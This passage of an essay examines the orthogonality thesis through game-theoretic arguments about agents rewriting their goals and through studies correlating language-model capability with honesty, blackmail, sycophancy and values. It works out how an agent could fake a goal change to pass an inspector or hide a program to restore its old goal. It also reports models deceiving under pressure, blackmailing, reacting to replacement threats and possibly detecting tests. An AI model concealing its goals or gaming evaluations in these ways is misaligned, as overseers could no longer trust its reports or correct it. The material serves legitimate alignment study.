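Several readers replied that the thesis had always been about design, and Millidge agreed that he needed another name for what he meant, perhaps "well-factoredness". His argument doesn't count against the strong thesis, because a paperclip AI can specialise too. But it does count against defending that thesis by imagining a planner with replaceable goals, since such a planner would be inefficient.

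### A proposed disproof

The mathematician Sicart offered a proof on LessWrong that the strong thesis is false. He argued that in some games an agent that pursues something as a final goal achieves less of it than one that pursues it for some other reason. For example, a powerful rival might read other agents' programs and destroy any agent that wants paperclips for their own sake, but spare those that make paperclips for pay. The agent that wants paperclips for their own sake would then make fewer, however well it planned.

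One reader replied that such an agent would rewrite itself into the kind that does better. Sicart then limited his claim to agents that can never change their goals. The reply only partly succeeds anyway, since an agent that rewrites itself this way no longer has the original final goal. Another reader answered that the strong thesis holds wherever results depend only on what an agent does, not on how it works inside.

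The example shows a difference between two ways Yudkowsky states his thesis. The first is about the thinking an agent needs, which Sicart's games don't make any harder. The second is that an agent that wants something can be at least as good at achieving it as an agent paid to achieve it. Sicart is right that this second version is false if it must hold in every possible environment.

### Easy to pursue but hard to train

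"No extra difficulty" describes an agent that already exists. A goal that adds no difficulty for such an agent can still be far harder to produce in training than another goal. Suppose that a training method picked programs at random, and that each extra bit of length halved a program's chances. If two agents planned equally well but one was 20 bits longer because its goal was unrelated to the rest of its program, the extra bits would make no noticeable difference to performance, but the method would produce the shorter agent about a million times as often.

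Real training methods, by contrast, produce some goals much more easily than others. One reader of *orthogonality is expensive* suggested that a language model can readily pursue any goal that people might plausibly have, because it has learned from what people write. Another expected that an AI trained to play games would learn to seek power easily and to hold a friendly conversation with difficulty, and that a chatbot would be the reverse. These are guesses, but they fit the experiments in which models adopted villainous characters that they had apparently learned from stories. A developer could probably train a flatterer in an afternoon and might never manage to train an agent that wants only paperclips, but that difference wouldn't count against the strong thesis.

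Human welfare may be a goal of this kind. If the strong thesis is true, an AI devoted to human welfare could be as capable as one paid to promote it. Its developers would still have to install and verify that goal, and the finished agent's ability to plan well would not make either task easier.

For the same reason, a failed attempt to train some goal is not evidence against the strong thesis. Better evidence would come from comparing an AI that wants something for its own sake with an equally powerful one that pursues the same thing on instruction, as in the argument from payment. Studies that measure losses of ability after fine-tuning don't make this comparison.

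## Whether the pairing must hold in every environment

Sicart's imagined rival, which destroys any agent that wants paperclips for their own sake, is a problem for paperclip agents however well they plan. Miller and colleagues examine more ordinary effects of other agents, which matter if each pairing of intelligence and goal has to be possible in any environment and not just in at least one. If e stands for an environment, and we set aside the exceptions covered by "more or less", the two readings are:

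**Any environment: ∀k ∀g ∀e (level k and goal g are compatible in e)**

**Some environment: ∀k ∀g ∃e (level k and goal g are compatible in e)**

The "strong" and "weak" theses here are those of Miller and colleagues, not Arbital's. An agent that wants paperclips might plan as well as one paid to make them, as Arbital's strong thesis requires, and still have to give up its goal to get along with its neighbours.

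If "any environment" includes every imaginable one, the first reading is obviously false, because a world of thin hydrogen gas contains no agents. Miller and colleagues make the more interesting claim that the need to be trusted, a common feature of environments, could be enough to change an agent's goal.

### Changing a goal in order to serve it

An agent that wants paperclips usually has good reason to protect that goal, but when other agents can see part of what it wants, it may get more paperclips by coming to value something else as well.

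Economists had explored this idea long before. Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, asks whether a self-interested person would choose to have a conscience. He points out that a blush can embarrass a liar by giving away the lie, but being known as a blusher can be a great advantage when a deal depends on trust. Bostrom likewise suggests that an agent might make keeping its commitments a final goal and let others verify that it had done so.

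Miller and colleagues give three conditions for a change of this kind:

1. The agent expects to do better, as judged by its present goal, if it changes that goal.
2. It cares how other agents will treat it.
3. Other agents can at least partly observe its goal.

The first condition determines whether a rational agent would make the change. The other two describe when the first is likely to hold.

In the published reviews of *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, one referee thought the first condition was close to a contradiction. The referee argued that if acting on the new goal would produce more paperclips, the agent could act that way and keep the old goal. Miller and colleagues answered with the example of a gunman who has a brain scanner and will shoot unless you change what you want. Changing only your behaviour won't help, because he responds to the goal itself. The referee accepted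 the example but doubted that it was typical.

A theorem by Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, seems to rule out such changes. They prove that an agent that foresees the effects of modifying itself, and judges the future by its present utility function, will keep acting as well as possible by that function however it modifies itself. But they assume that the agent's modifications to itself can't affect what it observes. The gunman violates this assumption, and so does anyone who inspects an agent's goals before deciding whether to deal with it.

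### A promise game

Miller and colleagues describe a game in which an agent promises to reward Alice if she treats it well. In a version with invented pay-offs, a paperclip maximizer has enough wire for 100 paperclips. If Alice lends it steel, it can make 300. It promises to pay her afterwards, which would leave it with 200.

| What happens | Paperclips | Alice's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Alice doesn't lend | 100 | $0 |
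| Alice lends and the agent pays | 200 | $10 |
| Alice lends and the agent doesn't pay | 300 | −$10 |

Once the agent has the steel, it will get more paperclips by not paying. Alice foresees this and doesn't lend, so the agent makes only 100.

Now suppose that the agent can rewrite its utility function before it asks for the loan. If N is the number of paperclips and B is the number of promises it breaks, it makes this change:

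**Old: U = N. New: U′ = N − 150B.**

With the new function, paying is worth 200 and not paying is worth 300 − 150 = 150, so the agent will pay. Alice inspects the function, works this out and lends the steel. The agent makes 200 paperclips instead of 100, so the change served its old goal. It also won't want to change back once it has the steel, because that would lead it to break its promise, which it now wants to avoid.

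It would do even better by deceiving Alice. Suppose that an agent that only pretends to have changed passes her inspection with probability r, and that she refuses to lend if she catches it. It can then expect this many paperclips:

**300r + 100(1 − r) = 100 + 200r**

This is more than 200 if r is above one half. But if Alice knows that her inspection is this unreliable, she won't lend based on it, so even an agent that sincerely changes its goal will gain nothing. Miller and colleagues therefore expect many agents to work to make their goal changes credible. They also expect an agent that has changed its goal to search itself for a hidden program, planted by its past self, that would restore the old goal.

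The agent has to understand Alice's reasoning to see the benefit of changing its goal. A less intelligent paperclip agent might keep its goal and go on making 100 paperclips. An agent's final goal in this environment would therefore depend partly on its intelligence, so Miller and colleagues think the thesis fails if it is read as applying to any environment.

The restriction on goals is quite mild, however. The changed agent still wants paperclips, and an agent that wanted trees could get the same loan by subtracting 150B from its count of trees. Alice's caution favours adding one term to a goal, but the rest of the goal can still vary.

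### Three kinds of environment

Miller and colleagues distinguish environments by how much the agent has to care about others. If it is by far the most powerful agent, it can simply take Alice's steel, so it has no reason to change its goal. They accept that the orthogonality thesis holds in this case. That makes the some-environment reading true, because it requires only one suitable environment for each pairing.

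If the agent has a few rivals strong enough to matter, it will probably make some changes to its goals, though which ones will depend on the situation. An agent that hates to receive less than $80 of a shared $100 will probably get $80, unless it meets another like itself, in which case neither gets anything. An agent that wants paperclips and expects enemies might make itself loathe green paperclips. Its enemies would then try to hurt it by making green paperclips, which would still count towards its original goal.

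Even honesty can put an agent at a disadvantage. In another of their games, an agent defends a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. The attacker leaves the castle alone if he knows it is strong, destroys it if he knows it is weak, and raids the fields if he is unsure. Suppose the agent loses 0, 10 and 3 in these outcomes, respectively. An agent that can't lie will announce a strong castle, so its silence reveals a weak one, and its average loss is 5. The attacker can't believe a known liar, so he always raids the fields, and the liar loses 3.

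A reader commenting on *New AI paper with James Miller and Roman Yampolskiy* (Häggström, 2020) suggested that the agent could use a public random number generator to decide when to stay silent about a strong castle. Suppose the attacker only raids if he thinks the castle has at least a one in four chance of being strong. If the agent can commit to staying silent about a third of strong castles, exactly one in four of the castles it is silent about will be strong. Its average loss then falls to 2, which is better than being a known liar. So whether honesty benefits the agent can depend on what other means of commitment are available.

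Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2003), in *What to Maximize if You Must*, proved that in almost every game of a broad class, some amount of almost any kind of distortion of a player's goals benefits that player, provided that opponents can see it. If a player is already doing as well as possible, a small distortion of size ε causes a direct loss roughly proportional to ε², while the effect of the opponents' response is roughly proportional to ε. When ε is 0.01, ε² is only 0.0001. But the helpful distortion may be a little altruism in one game and a little spite in another, so the theorem gives no reason to expect all agents to change in the same way.

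Miller and colleagues think agents' utility functions might converge under intense competition. They mean that many agents compete for resources they need to survive, a slight disadvantage is fatal, all have the same technology, and they don't coordinate to limit the competition. Part of an agent's utility function may serve to influence other agents, for example by making the agent a trustworthy ally. If devoting a larger share to this brings more resources, an agent at 51% will outcompete one at 50%, another at 52% will outcompete both, and so on until the share is close to 100%. The survivors might then have nearly the same utility function, with little of it left for other goals, such as making paperclips.

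This is possible, but the argument depends on all four features and on there being a single best way to influence others. Miller and colleagues themselves suggest that one utility function might be best near a black hole and another in the space between galaxies. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (Wang and Wu, 2025) offers some support for selection towards a particular kind of preference, though not towards a single goal. In its model, agents choose their partners, and evolution favours preferences that combine a liking for similar partners with efficient cooperation.

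A referee for *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* objected that the changes might make goals more diverse, or might never stabilize. The referee also pointed out that agents with the same goal should find it easier to coordinate, whereas the argument assumes that they don't. Whether they do depends on what "the same goal" means. Two agents that both want more paperclips to exist can cooperate, but two that each want their own survival may still fight.

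The referee added that agents might converge by averaging their goals, which would leave the total concern for each goal about the same. If a paperclip agent and a thumbtack agent both adopt an equal mixture, each shifts half its concern to the other's goal, but paperclips still have half the total weight. Agents that started with different goals would end up with a different mixture. This kind of convergence therefore would not guarantee that agents come to value human welfare if none of them did at the start.

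The same referee worried that readers would use *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* to dismiss the risks of AI. Miller and colleagues responded by adding "strong" to the paper's title and a sentence to its abstract stating that nothing in their analysis weakens the arguments about those risks.

### Earning trust without a new goal

The agent could also earn Alice's trust by signing a contract. Suppose a court will seize 150 paperclips if the agent doesn't pay her. Paying leaves the agent with 200 and not paying leaves it with 300 − 150 = 150, as in the game with the new utility function. Alice can then safely lend to the agent, even though it still wants only paperclips.

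It might not even need a court. The referee points to updateless decision theory, on which an agent follows the policy that would have been best to adopt at the outset. If Alice can predict the agent's policy, paying brings 200 paperclips and not paying brings 100, so the agent pays even when it already has the steel. The referee thinks agents would rather decide this way than change their goals, which could undermine the whole argument. Miller and colleagues chose not to discuss the theory in their paper.

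These are good objections to the claim that an agent would have to change its goal, but the alternatives won't always be available. A court can't punish an agent more powerful than itself, and Alice may find a decision procedure harder to check than a goal. Reputation may not be enough either. Miller and colleagues point out that an agent that can rewrite itself has less to lose by cheating, because it can make itself trustworthy afterwards.

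An agent has no reason to change its goals for Alice's sake if nobody can see them. In *Evolution of Preferences*, Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007) studied how much it matters whether players can see each other's preferences when those preferences evolve. They found that if players can see them, any stable outcome must be efficient. If they can't, it must be a Nash equilibrium, meaning no player could get a higher actual pay-off by changing only their own action. In the promise game, the only Nash equilibrium outcome is that Alice doesn't lend.

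Miller and colleagues expect an agent's behaviour to reveal its goals, especially when the observers are about as intelligent as the agent. Another referee doubted that seeing a goal would help much, since an agent that can edit its goal once can edit it again. A new goal that protects itself, like the one in the promise game, partly answers this objection, but only if Alice can also rule out a hidden way of changing back.

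### Existing and surviving

Suppose all three conditions hold and no contract is available. Someone could still build a highly intelligent paperclip agent and put it among powerful rivals. It would have its original goal until it rewrote itself or the rivals destroyed it, so the pairing of intelligence and goal would exist even there. Miller and colleagues' examples count against the any-environment reading only if "compatible" means that an agent would keep the pairing. That is a claim about what happens over time, and it is stronger than Bostrom's thesis requires.

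A kind of agent can be possible even if it would not survive in every environment. The dodo died out within about a century of Dutch sailors landing on Mauritius, but its extinction doesn't show that a large flightless pigeon was impossible. Whether a brilliant paperclip agent would survive depends on its rivals, what they can observe, and how much a small disadvantage, including any inefficiency caused by the goal itself, would reduce its chances. The answer might be different for an AI with no serious rivals.

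The answer also depends on whether the agent or its original goal is supposed to survive. In the promise game, the agent survives with a modified goal, and more paperclips exist than if it had refused the change. A series of such changes can turn out much worse for the original goal. Miller and colleagues imagine a paperclip agent and a thumbtack agent that form an alliance, each agreeing to value both products equally. They then meet a powerful third agent that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips and threatens war unless they adopt its goal. They agree, because by their shared goal the extra thumbtacks outweigh the loss of every paperclip. The first agent has accepted both changes voluntarily and now wants no paperclips to exist. To prevent this, Miller and colleagues suggest that when the agent first changes its goal, it should also make itself unwilling to accept any later change that would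 be worse for the original goal.

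## Possible in every combination or statistically independent

Whether a pairing of intelligence and goal can exist is a separate question from how often it occurs. If rivals destroyed nearly every agent that wanted paperclips, such agents would be rare but still possible. The word "orthogonal" can suggest either that every pairing is possible or that intelligence and goals are statistically independent.

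On Bostrom's graph, nearly every point stands for a possible agent. A graph of people's heights and weights also has axes at right angles, and within wide limits someone could exist at any point on it, even though tall people tend to be heavier.

In statistics, however, "orthogonal" often means uncorrelated, for a geometrical reason. Suppose we list how far each agent's intelligence is above or below the average, and do the same for some numerical score of its goals. Each list is then an arrow in a space with one dimension per agent. The correlation is the cosine of the angle between the arrows, so it is zero when they are at right angles. Armstrong invites a statistical reading by describing Bostrom's thesis in his abstract as the idea that goals and intelligence levels "are independent of each other", and many readers seem to take it that way, judging by a small online poll.

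### Three different claims

Let K be an agent's level of intelligence, G the category of its final goal, and S a score for that goal, such as how well it agrees with human welfare. E is the average over a population of agents, and P is a share of that population.

**Co-possibility: ∀k ∀g ◇∃x (Int(x) = k and Goal(x) = g)**

**Zero correlation: E[KS] = E[K] × E[S]**

**Independence: ∀k ∀g P(K = k and G = g) = P(K = k) × P(G = g)**

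Independence means that the mix of goals is the same at every level of intelligence. If 30% of all agents want paperclips, then 30% of the dim ones and 30% of the brilliant ones do too. Intelligence and goals then have zero correlation however one scores the goals, but they can also have zero correlation without being independent.

Unlike co-possibility, statistical independence requires a population, because the share of agents with a given goal depends on which agents you count. Intelligence and goals might be closely related among the language models that companies released this year and unrelated among all the machines that people will ever build. "All possible agents" becomes a population in this sense only when someone decides how much weight each agent gets. The weights can't be equal across an infinite list of goals, because the shares would add up to more than 100% if each were above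 zero, and to zero if each were zero.

Independence also depends on how one classifies goals. Suppose that half the agents at every level of intelligence are friendly to people, and that the rest want staples if they are dim and paperclips if they are clever. Their goals are independent of their intelligence if we classify them only as "friendly" or "other", but not if we split "other" into "staples" and "paperclips", because then learning that an agent is clever rules out staples.

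### Three invented populations

Here are 100 agents, classified by intelligence and goals:

| | Friendly | Other goals |
|---|---|---|
| High intelligence | 45 | 5 |
| Low intelligence | 5 | 45 |

Every pairing occurs, so every pairing is possible. But intelligence is highly informative. Half of all the agents are friendly, so before you know anything about an agent, your uncertainty about its goals is 1 bit, the same as for a coin toss. If you learn that it is highly intelligent, the chance that it is friendly rises to 90%, and your uncertainty falls to:

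**−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits**

Learning that an agent has low intelligence reduces your uncertainty about its goals by the same amount, so an agent's intelligence gives you about 0.53 bits of information about its goals. The correlation between intelligence and goals is 0.8.

In another population, the agents are split equally among levels 1, 2 and 3. Those at levels 1 and 3 are all friendly, with S = 1, and those at level 2 are all unfriendly, with S = 0. The average of K is 2, the average of S is 2/3, and the average of KS is (1 + 0 + 3)/3 = 4/3, which equals 2 × 2/3. The correlation is therefore zero, even though you can tell from an agent's level whether it is friendly. Correlation measures only an overall upward or downward trend, and here the fall in friendliness from level 1 to level 2 cancels the rise from level 2 to level 3.

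Finally, suppose that 99% of agents are friendly at every level of intelligence. Friendliness is then independent of intelligence, as it would be if 99% of agents at every level wanted only paperclips. Inferring from independence that a superintelligence will probably have bad goals therefore requires another premise about how rare good goals are. The unfriendly 1% in the first population could still matter, since a random group of 100 agents from it would have a 63% chance of including at least one unfriendly agent (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

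Co-possibility doesn't imply independence, as the 100 agents show, and independence doesn't generally imply co-possibility. If every agent in a population is friendly, friendliness is independent of intelligence in that population, even if brilliant unfriendly agents are impossible. Independence does imply co-possibility if every level of intelligence and every goal occurs somewhere in the population, because every pairing must then occur too. For example, if 10% of agents are brilliant and 2% want paperclips, independence requires that 0.2% are brilliant and want paperclips. But no real population includes anything close to every possible goal.

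### Moral knowledge and behaviour in early language models

Nobody can survey all possible agents, but researchers have compared many language models. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether tests of AI safety mostly measure general ability. They combined 26 chat models' results on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single score, weighted to capture as much of the variation between the models as possible. It captured about 71%. They then calculated the rank correlation between this score and each safety test, which runs from −1 if the two put the models in opposite orders to 1 if the orders are identical.

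The correlation was 0.82 for ETHICS, which tests whether a model recognises everyday moral considerations. It was negative for two tests of behaviour. More capable models were more likely to repeat a user's preferred answer (−0.67) and did worse on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games used to measure harmful and power-seeking choices (−0.50). On three tests of bias, the correlations ranged from −0.37 to 0.33.

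Ren and colleagues count negative correlations as low because they were looking for safety tests that merely measure ability. But a correlation of −0.67 is as strong as one of 0.67, so it is equally good evidence against statistical independence. Their results fit the idea that an agent can know what people call right without being motivated by it. The results also come from older models, ranging from one with half a billion parameters to Llama 3 70B and Mixtral 8x22B, all far less capable than the best models of 2026.

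### Whether more capable models have more similar values

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tried to measure values more directly. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. For each model, they then estimated an average utility μ and a spread σ for every outcome, using this formula:

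**P(the model prefers x to y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))**

If x has a mean utility of 1, y has a mean utility of 0, and both have a variance of 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

Models with higher MMLU scores had utilities more similar to one another's. They also placed less value on gaining power by coercion and were more opposed to having their values changed. Their preferences were more consistent too. For example, the value they gave an uncertain event was closer to the average value of its possible results, and the size of this gap correlated at −0.68 with MMLU scores. So in this group of models, capability was related to several features of their stated values, some reassuring and some not.

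The models' values seem to converge, but not on human welfare. GPT-4o's choices implied that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Mazeika and colleagues suspect the models' values became similar because the models learned from much of the same text.

Part of the similarity may also come from less noise in the answers. Suppose two models have identical values, but noise accounts for half the variance in each one's measured utilities. The correlation between their measured utilities will be only 0.5, but it will be 0.9 if noise accounts for a tenth of the variance. Weaker models answer less consistently, so measured similarity could rise with capability even if the models' underlying values were equally similar at every level of capability.

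*Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) reports that measured values became more tightly clustered over successive generations of the GPT, Qwen and Llama models. But training a model to follow instructions also made its values more tightly clustered and shifted their centre. That comparison used versions of the same underlying model, so the change came from training rather than from a generational gain in intelligence.

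*The Hot Mess of AI* found that the effect of scale on incoherent behaviour varied by task, and that larger, more capable models were more incoherent in several settings.

### Capability and misconduct

Other researchers have compared capability with how models behave under pressure or when given a chance to do harm. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) tests whether models lie under pressure, as distinct from making honest mistakes. The LessWrong post *smarter models lie less* compares results from the same test with three measures of ability.

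Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, gave models 100 decisions to make in fictional scenarios where they could blackmail someone or leak information. The researchers measured capability by combining MMLU scores with scores on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) tested AI agents that operate phones and measured how often they chose safely at risky moments, counting only cases where they took a relevant action.

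A positive correlation in this table means that more capable models behaved better. Some figures are rank correlations and others are ordinary correlations.

| Source | Models or versions | Capability measure | Conduct measure | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The MASK Benchmark* | 27 | Computation used in training | Honesty | −0.60 |
| *smarter models lie less* | 28 | Humanity's Last Exam | Honesty | 0.15 |
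| *smarter models lie less* | 26 | ARC-AGI-1 | Honesty | 0.52 |
| *smarter models lie less* | 24 | LiveBench | Honesty | 0.47 |
| Wang and colleagues, original group | 21 | MMLU and GPQA | Avoiding blackmail and leaks | −0.44 |
| Wang and colleagues, added models | 19 | MMLU and GPQA | Avoiding blackmail and leaks | 0.07 |
| *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* | 8 | Ordinary phone tasks | Safe choices | 0.24 |

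Even for one test of honesty, the correlation can be clearly negative or clearly positive. The 27 models came from the GPT, Llama, Qwen, Claude and DeepSeek families, while the LessWrong post also includes Google's Gemini. Leaving out Gemini 2.5 Pro, which lied unusually often for its ability, raised the post's three correlations to 0.32, 0.58 and 0.59. Training computation is also a different measure from test performance.

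Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.16 when they pooled their 40 models, but the margin of error was wide enough to include the original −0.44. Correlations from small groups of models can be very misleading. Among the first nine models they tested, MMLU scores had a correlation of 0.85 with the ability to recognise harmless behaviour as harmless, but with 20 models the correlation was 0.16.

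Models of similar ability can also behave very differently. In the phone tests, one agent completed 53.0% of ordinary tasks and chose safely 88.0% of the time, while another completed 52.8% and chose safely 31.4% of the time. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how readily models use dangerous capabilities in areas such as cybersecurity, found a correlation of about 0.10 between general quality and safety, so a linear relationship accounts for about 1% of the variation.

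The type of misconduct matters as well. *DecepEval* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models 1,532 tasks, each in a neutral version and a version that tempted the model to deceive, for example with a threat or a reward. In the tempting versions, Claude Haiku 4.5 deceived in 67% of tasks that involved reporting tool results and 28% of coding tasks. The more capable Claude Opus 5 deceived less often in the reporting tasks (36%) but more often in the coding tasks (64%). A single figure for deception would hide this difference.

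*HEARSAYBENCH* (2026) scored 15 models on scenarios about human rights. Claude Opus 4.8 beat Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 0.71 points on capability but was 0.09 points worse on avoiding harm. Gemini 3.1 Pro was 0.61 points more capable than Gemini 3 Flash and only 0.11 points safer.

Some abilities may make certain kinds of misconduct more likely. In *Intelligence Without Integrity*, Allen and Peterson (2026) asked 14 models to analyse simulated data on hospital mergers with a known effect on prices. When the user wanted to find out the effect, the newest models were generally the most accurate. When the user wanted to show that prices had not risen, those models were often the ones that lowered their estimates most. Allen and Peterson suggest that skill at reading context helps a model both analyse data and detect what the user wants to hear. That may be true of current models, but an agent could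 detect what a user wants and ignore it.

In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) examined what prompts misconduct in 23 models, using more than 600,000 runs across 11 simulated situations. They varied strategic factors, such as a threat to replace the AI, and non-strategic ones, such as how much irrelevant text the model had to read. Strategic factors didn't become more or less important as capability increased. More capable models seemed to react more strongly to a conflict between their goals and people's, but in at least one situation they may only have been stopping to ask the user for clarification.

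Researchers have also compared how easily training makes models misbehave. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) fine-tuned 13 models on insecure code and found a correlation of 0.67 between a model's size and how misaligned it became. Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship among the eight models they tested. The two results are compatible, because most of the correlation came from models with more than 200 billion parameters, and the largest model Domingues and colleagues tested had 70 billion.

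### Why these correlations do not extend to all possible agents

These results count against strict independence between capability and values among current language models, at least for some measures. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* gives a reason to expect the two to be related. It argues that training selects a language model's answers for being both correct and good, so its knowledge and values develop together. For example, it says there is no chance that a model asked to design a paperclip factory would suggest human flesh as a raw material. But this argument is about one way of training models, and researchers who installed malicious dispositions in capable models selected for something else.

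Companies could also create a correlation without intelligence affecting goals. Suppose the 50 highly intelligent agents in the first invented population came from a careful company, which makes 90% of its agents friendly whatever their ability, and the 50 agents of low intelligence came from a careless company, which makes only 10% friendly. Intelligence would still give 0.53 bits of information about goals, but only because it indicates which company made the agent. If the careless company learned to build highly intelligent agents, only 10% of them would be friendly.

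There is some evidence that developers matter in this way. Among models from the same organisation, Wang and colleagues found that the correlation between capability and avoiding blackmail or leaks averaged only −0.14. After they adjusted for capability, differences between organisations accounted for about a third of the variation in how models ranked on this measure, and more than half of the variation in how they ranked on resisting prompts designed to get round safeguards. These estimates rest on a few models from each organisation. Models from one developer also often share data and methods, so 40 models provide less evidence than 40 separately designed agents would.

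Deciding which models to release can also create a correlation. If companies build 50 capable models and 50 weak ones, and half of each group is well behaved, capability and behaviour are independent. Suppose the companies then release all of them except the 25 that are both weak and badly behaved, which nobody would buy. All the weak models on the market are well behaved, but only half the capable ones are, so the correlation between capability and good behaviour among released models is −0.5.

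None of these samples includes a machine far more intelligent than people, or one built without human writing. The tests also measure conduct, and a model that never blackmails anyone may only have learned that blackmail scenarios are usually tests.

Even a perfect correlation among all existing models would not refute co-possibility, because the missing combinations might be ones that nobody has built.

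## The charge that the catastrophe argument shifts between readings

The catastrophe argument holds that highly capable AI may have goals whose pursuit would kill or permanently disempower humanity. Critics have accused its defenders of equivocation, which means using the same words in different senses at different steps. Most of these critics think that defenders show that an AI with bad goals is possible and then write as if they had shown that it is likely. A brilliant paperclip agent, for example, may be possible and yet very unlikely ever to exist. Müller and Cannon instead object to how the argument uses the word "intelligence".

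### From possible to likely

Geraschenko suspected that people switch between two meanings of the thesis, which he called "true-but-useless" and "useful-but-implausible". Besides agents with circular preferences, he tested the thesis on several other kinds, including an arbitrarily powerful agent that never reflects on itself. He suspected that if such agents easily count as possible, people are defining the space of minds too broadly to learn much from it.

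Yudkowsky replied that powerful unreflective agents might exist in theory, but that this might tell us little about most AIs that will exist in the long run. Geraschenko wanted people to draw the same distinction for paperclip agents. He agreed that it was unreasonable to claim that every AI must end up with certain goals, but he thought most arguments for orthogonality didn't establish it "for agents we ought to care about".

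Sasha Cooper developed the charge in *A Tale of 2.5 Orthogonality Theses*, which separates three claims:

- It is theoretically possible to combine high intelligence with almost any motivation, so AI will not necessarily be friendly.
- There is a substantial chance that AI will be unfriendly.
- Intelligence and motivation are almost entirely independent, so AI will almost certainly be unfriendly.

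Cooper calls shifting between these claims a motte-and-bailey argument, after a medieval castle design. People preferred to live in the bailey, an exposed courtyard, and retreated to the motte, a fortified mound, when under attack. The claim about possibility is the motte because it is the easiest to defend.

Independence alone doesn't make an unfriendly AI likely. The last claim also requires that very few goals are safe for people and that an AI's goal is like a random draw from all possible goals. But the possibility of strange agents doesn't imply that developers will pick goals at random, and most developers would much prefer an AI that doesn't kill them.

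Cooper ran two small online polls to find out how people understand the thesis. In one, 14 of 16 respondents took it to imply that intelligence and goals have no relationship, or only an extremely weak one. Someone then pointed out that respondents might have taken "no relationship" to mean only that neither strictly implies the other. In the other poll, which was worded differently, 10 of 13 people chose options about theoretical possibility. But an early commenter had written that the claim of no statistical relationship was clearly false, which may have discouraged others from choosing it.

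The gap between the two results is so large that sampling error is unlikely to explain it. The wording, the comment or a different mix of respondents probably caused it. Cooper guesses that between 20% and 80% of people in the effective altruism movement who know the thesis take it to mean independence, and the polls hardly justify a more precise estimate.

The AI researcher Nora Belrose and the philosopher and psychologist Lance Bush made a similar charge in a recorded discussion in 2024. *Contra Nora Belrose on Orthogonality Thesis Being Trivial*, a post on LessWrong, quotes Belrose's view that the thesis is "trivial, false or meaningless/confused". According to Belrose, it is trivial if it says only that various pairs of intelligence and goal are possible, and false if it is about how probable particular pairs are. Belrose also thinks the thesis is trivially true only under unhelpful definitions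 of "intelligence" and "goal". Belrose accuses Bostrom of inferring probability from possibility in his 2014 book, arguing that Bostrom would otherwise have had little reason to mention such a weak claim.

Belrose's options leave out Cooper's second claim. It is false that every goal is equally likely at every level of intelligence, but the claim that there is a substantial chance of unfriendly AI is neither trivial nor obviously false. That claim still needs evidence, however, and the thesis doesn't provide any.

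### What Bostrom and Armstrong wrote

In the conclusion of his 2012 paper, Bostrom writes that "we cannot blithely assume" that a superintelligence will necessarily share values such as benevolence or scientific curiosity. This claim denies only that good values are guaranteed, so it fits the footnote in which he limits the thesis to logical possibility. He adds that a superintelligence that cares only about calculating the decimals of pi is "no less possible—and probably technically easier" to build than one with such values.

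The remark about what is easier to build bears on likelihood, and it doesn't follow from the thesis. In the 2014 book, Bostrom strengthened it to "a lot easier" and inferred that, without special effort, the first superintelligence might have some random or very simple goal. One reader pointed Belrose to this passage as evidence that Bostrom avoided the fallacy. The reader seems to be right, because Bostrom infers what may happen from what is easier to build rather than from what is possible.

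But he spends several pages on possibility and half a sentence on ease, so readers understandably think the argument rests entirely on the thesis. The claim about ease also looks weaker now, because the experiments on language models suggest that the easiest dispositions to install are ones that already appear in human writing, unlike a desire for nothing but the decimals of pi.

Another passage is evidence against the reading that Bostrom thinks an AI's goals will be random. He names three ways to predict what a superintelligence will do. If its designers are competent, we can expect it to have the goal they chose. If they make it by copying a human brain, it may inherit that person's motives. Whatever its final goal is, it will probably have certain instrumental goals. The first two methods would be useless if an AI's goals had nothing to do with how people made it.

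Armstrong introduces the subject less consistently. He begins with famous scientists, from the humanitarian Darwin to the vindictive Newton, and says their intelligence and ethics seem to vary independently "to some extent". That is a statistical observation about real people, whereas his thesis is about which agents can exist or which ones people could build. He starts with the bolder reading and then defends a more modest one. The critics describe the reverse order, but a reader could still easily think he had defended both.

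Armstrong concludes that we can't rely on an agent to be moral just because it is superintelligent. Cooper objects that we rely on many things without being certain of them, so Armstrong's conclusion sounds like a claim that the danger is large enough to matter in practice. But I could refuse to rely on an uninspected bridge without thinking it will probably collapse. Armstrong's conclusion likewise supports inspecting an AI's goals, but it is not an estimate of how often an inspection would find something wrong.

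### How later writers use the thesis

Some later writers do make the bolder claim. Cooper quotes an article by David Denkenberger and colleagues comparing the value of emergency foods and AI safety work. It describes a superintelligence's goals as "essentially arbitrary" and cites Bostrom's 2012 paper, which doesn't support that description. Another of Cooper's examples, from the philosopher William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*, is weaker. MacAskill describes the scenario most associated with Bostrom's book and says the AI's aims would almost certainly differ from humanity's. He doesn't mention orthogonality in that sentence, so he may have had other reasons in mind.

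Readers of Cooper's post also discussed Yudkowsky's reply to the economist Bryan Caplan. Yudkowsky listed orthogonality, instrumental convergence and the possibility of very rapid gains in capability, and concluded that unfriendly AI is a critical problem. One reader objected that this shows only that AI might not be friendly, not that friendly AI is unlikely or hard to build. The reader added that people could in principle design cars to serve almost any goal, but one can infer very little from that about the cars they will actually make. Another reader pointed out that Yudkowsky's next sentence introduces "further reasons" why the problem might be difficult. He therefore treated the difficulty as a separate question, but called the problem critical before answering it.

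Critics of the thesis can also make it stronger than it is. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* takes it to assume an "absolute separation" between intelligence and values, which is a claim about how minds are organised. The paper argues that such a separation would leave an agent unable to tell what is relevant. A chess player with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns faces this many sequences:

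**30⁶⁰ ≈ 4 × 10⁸⁸**

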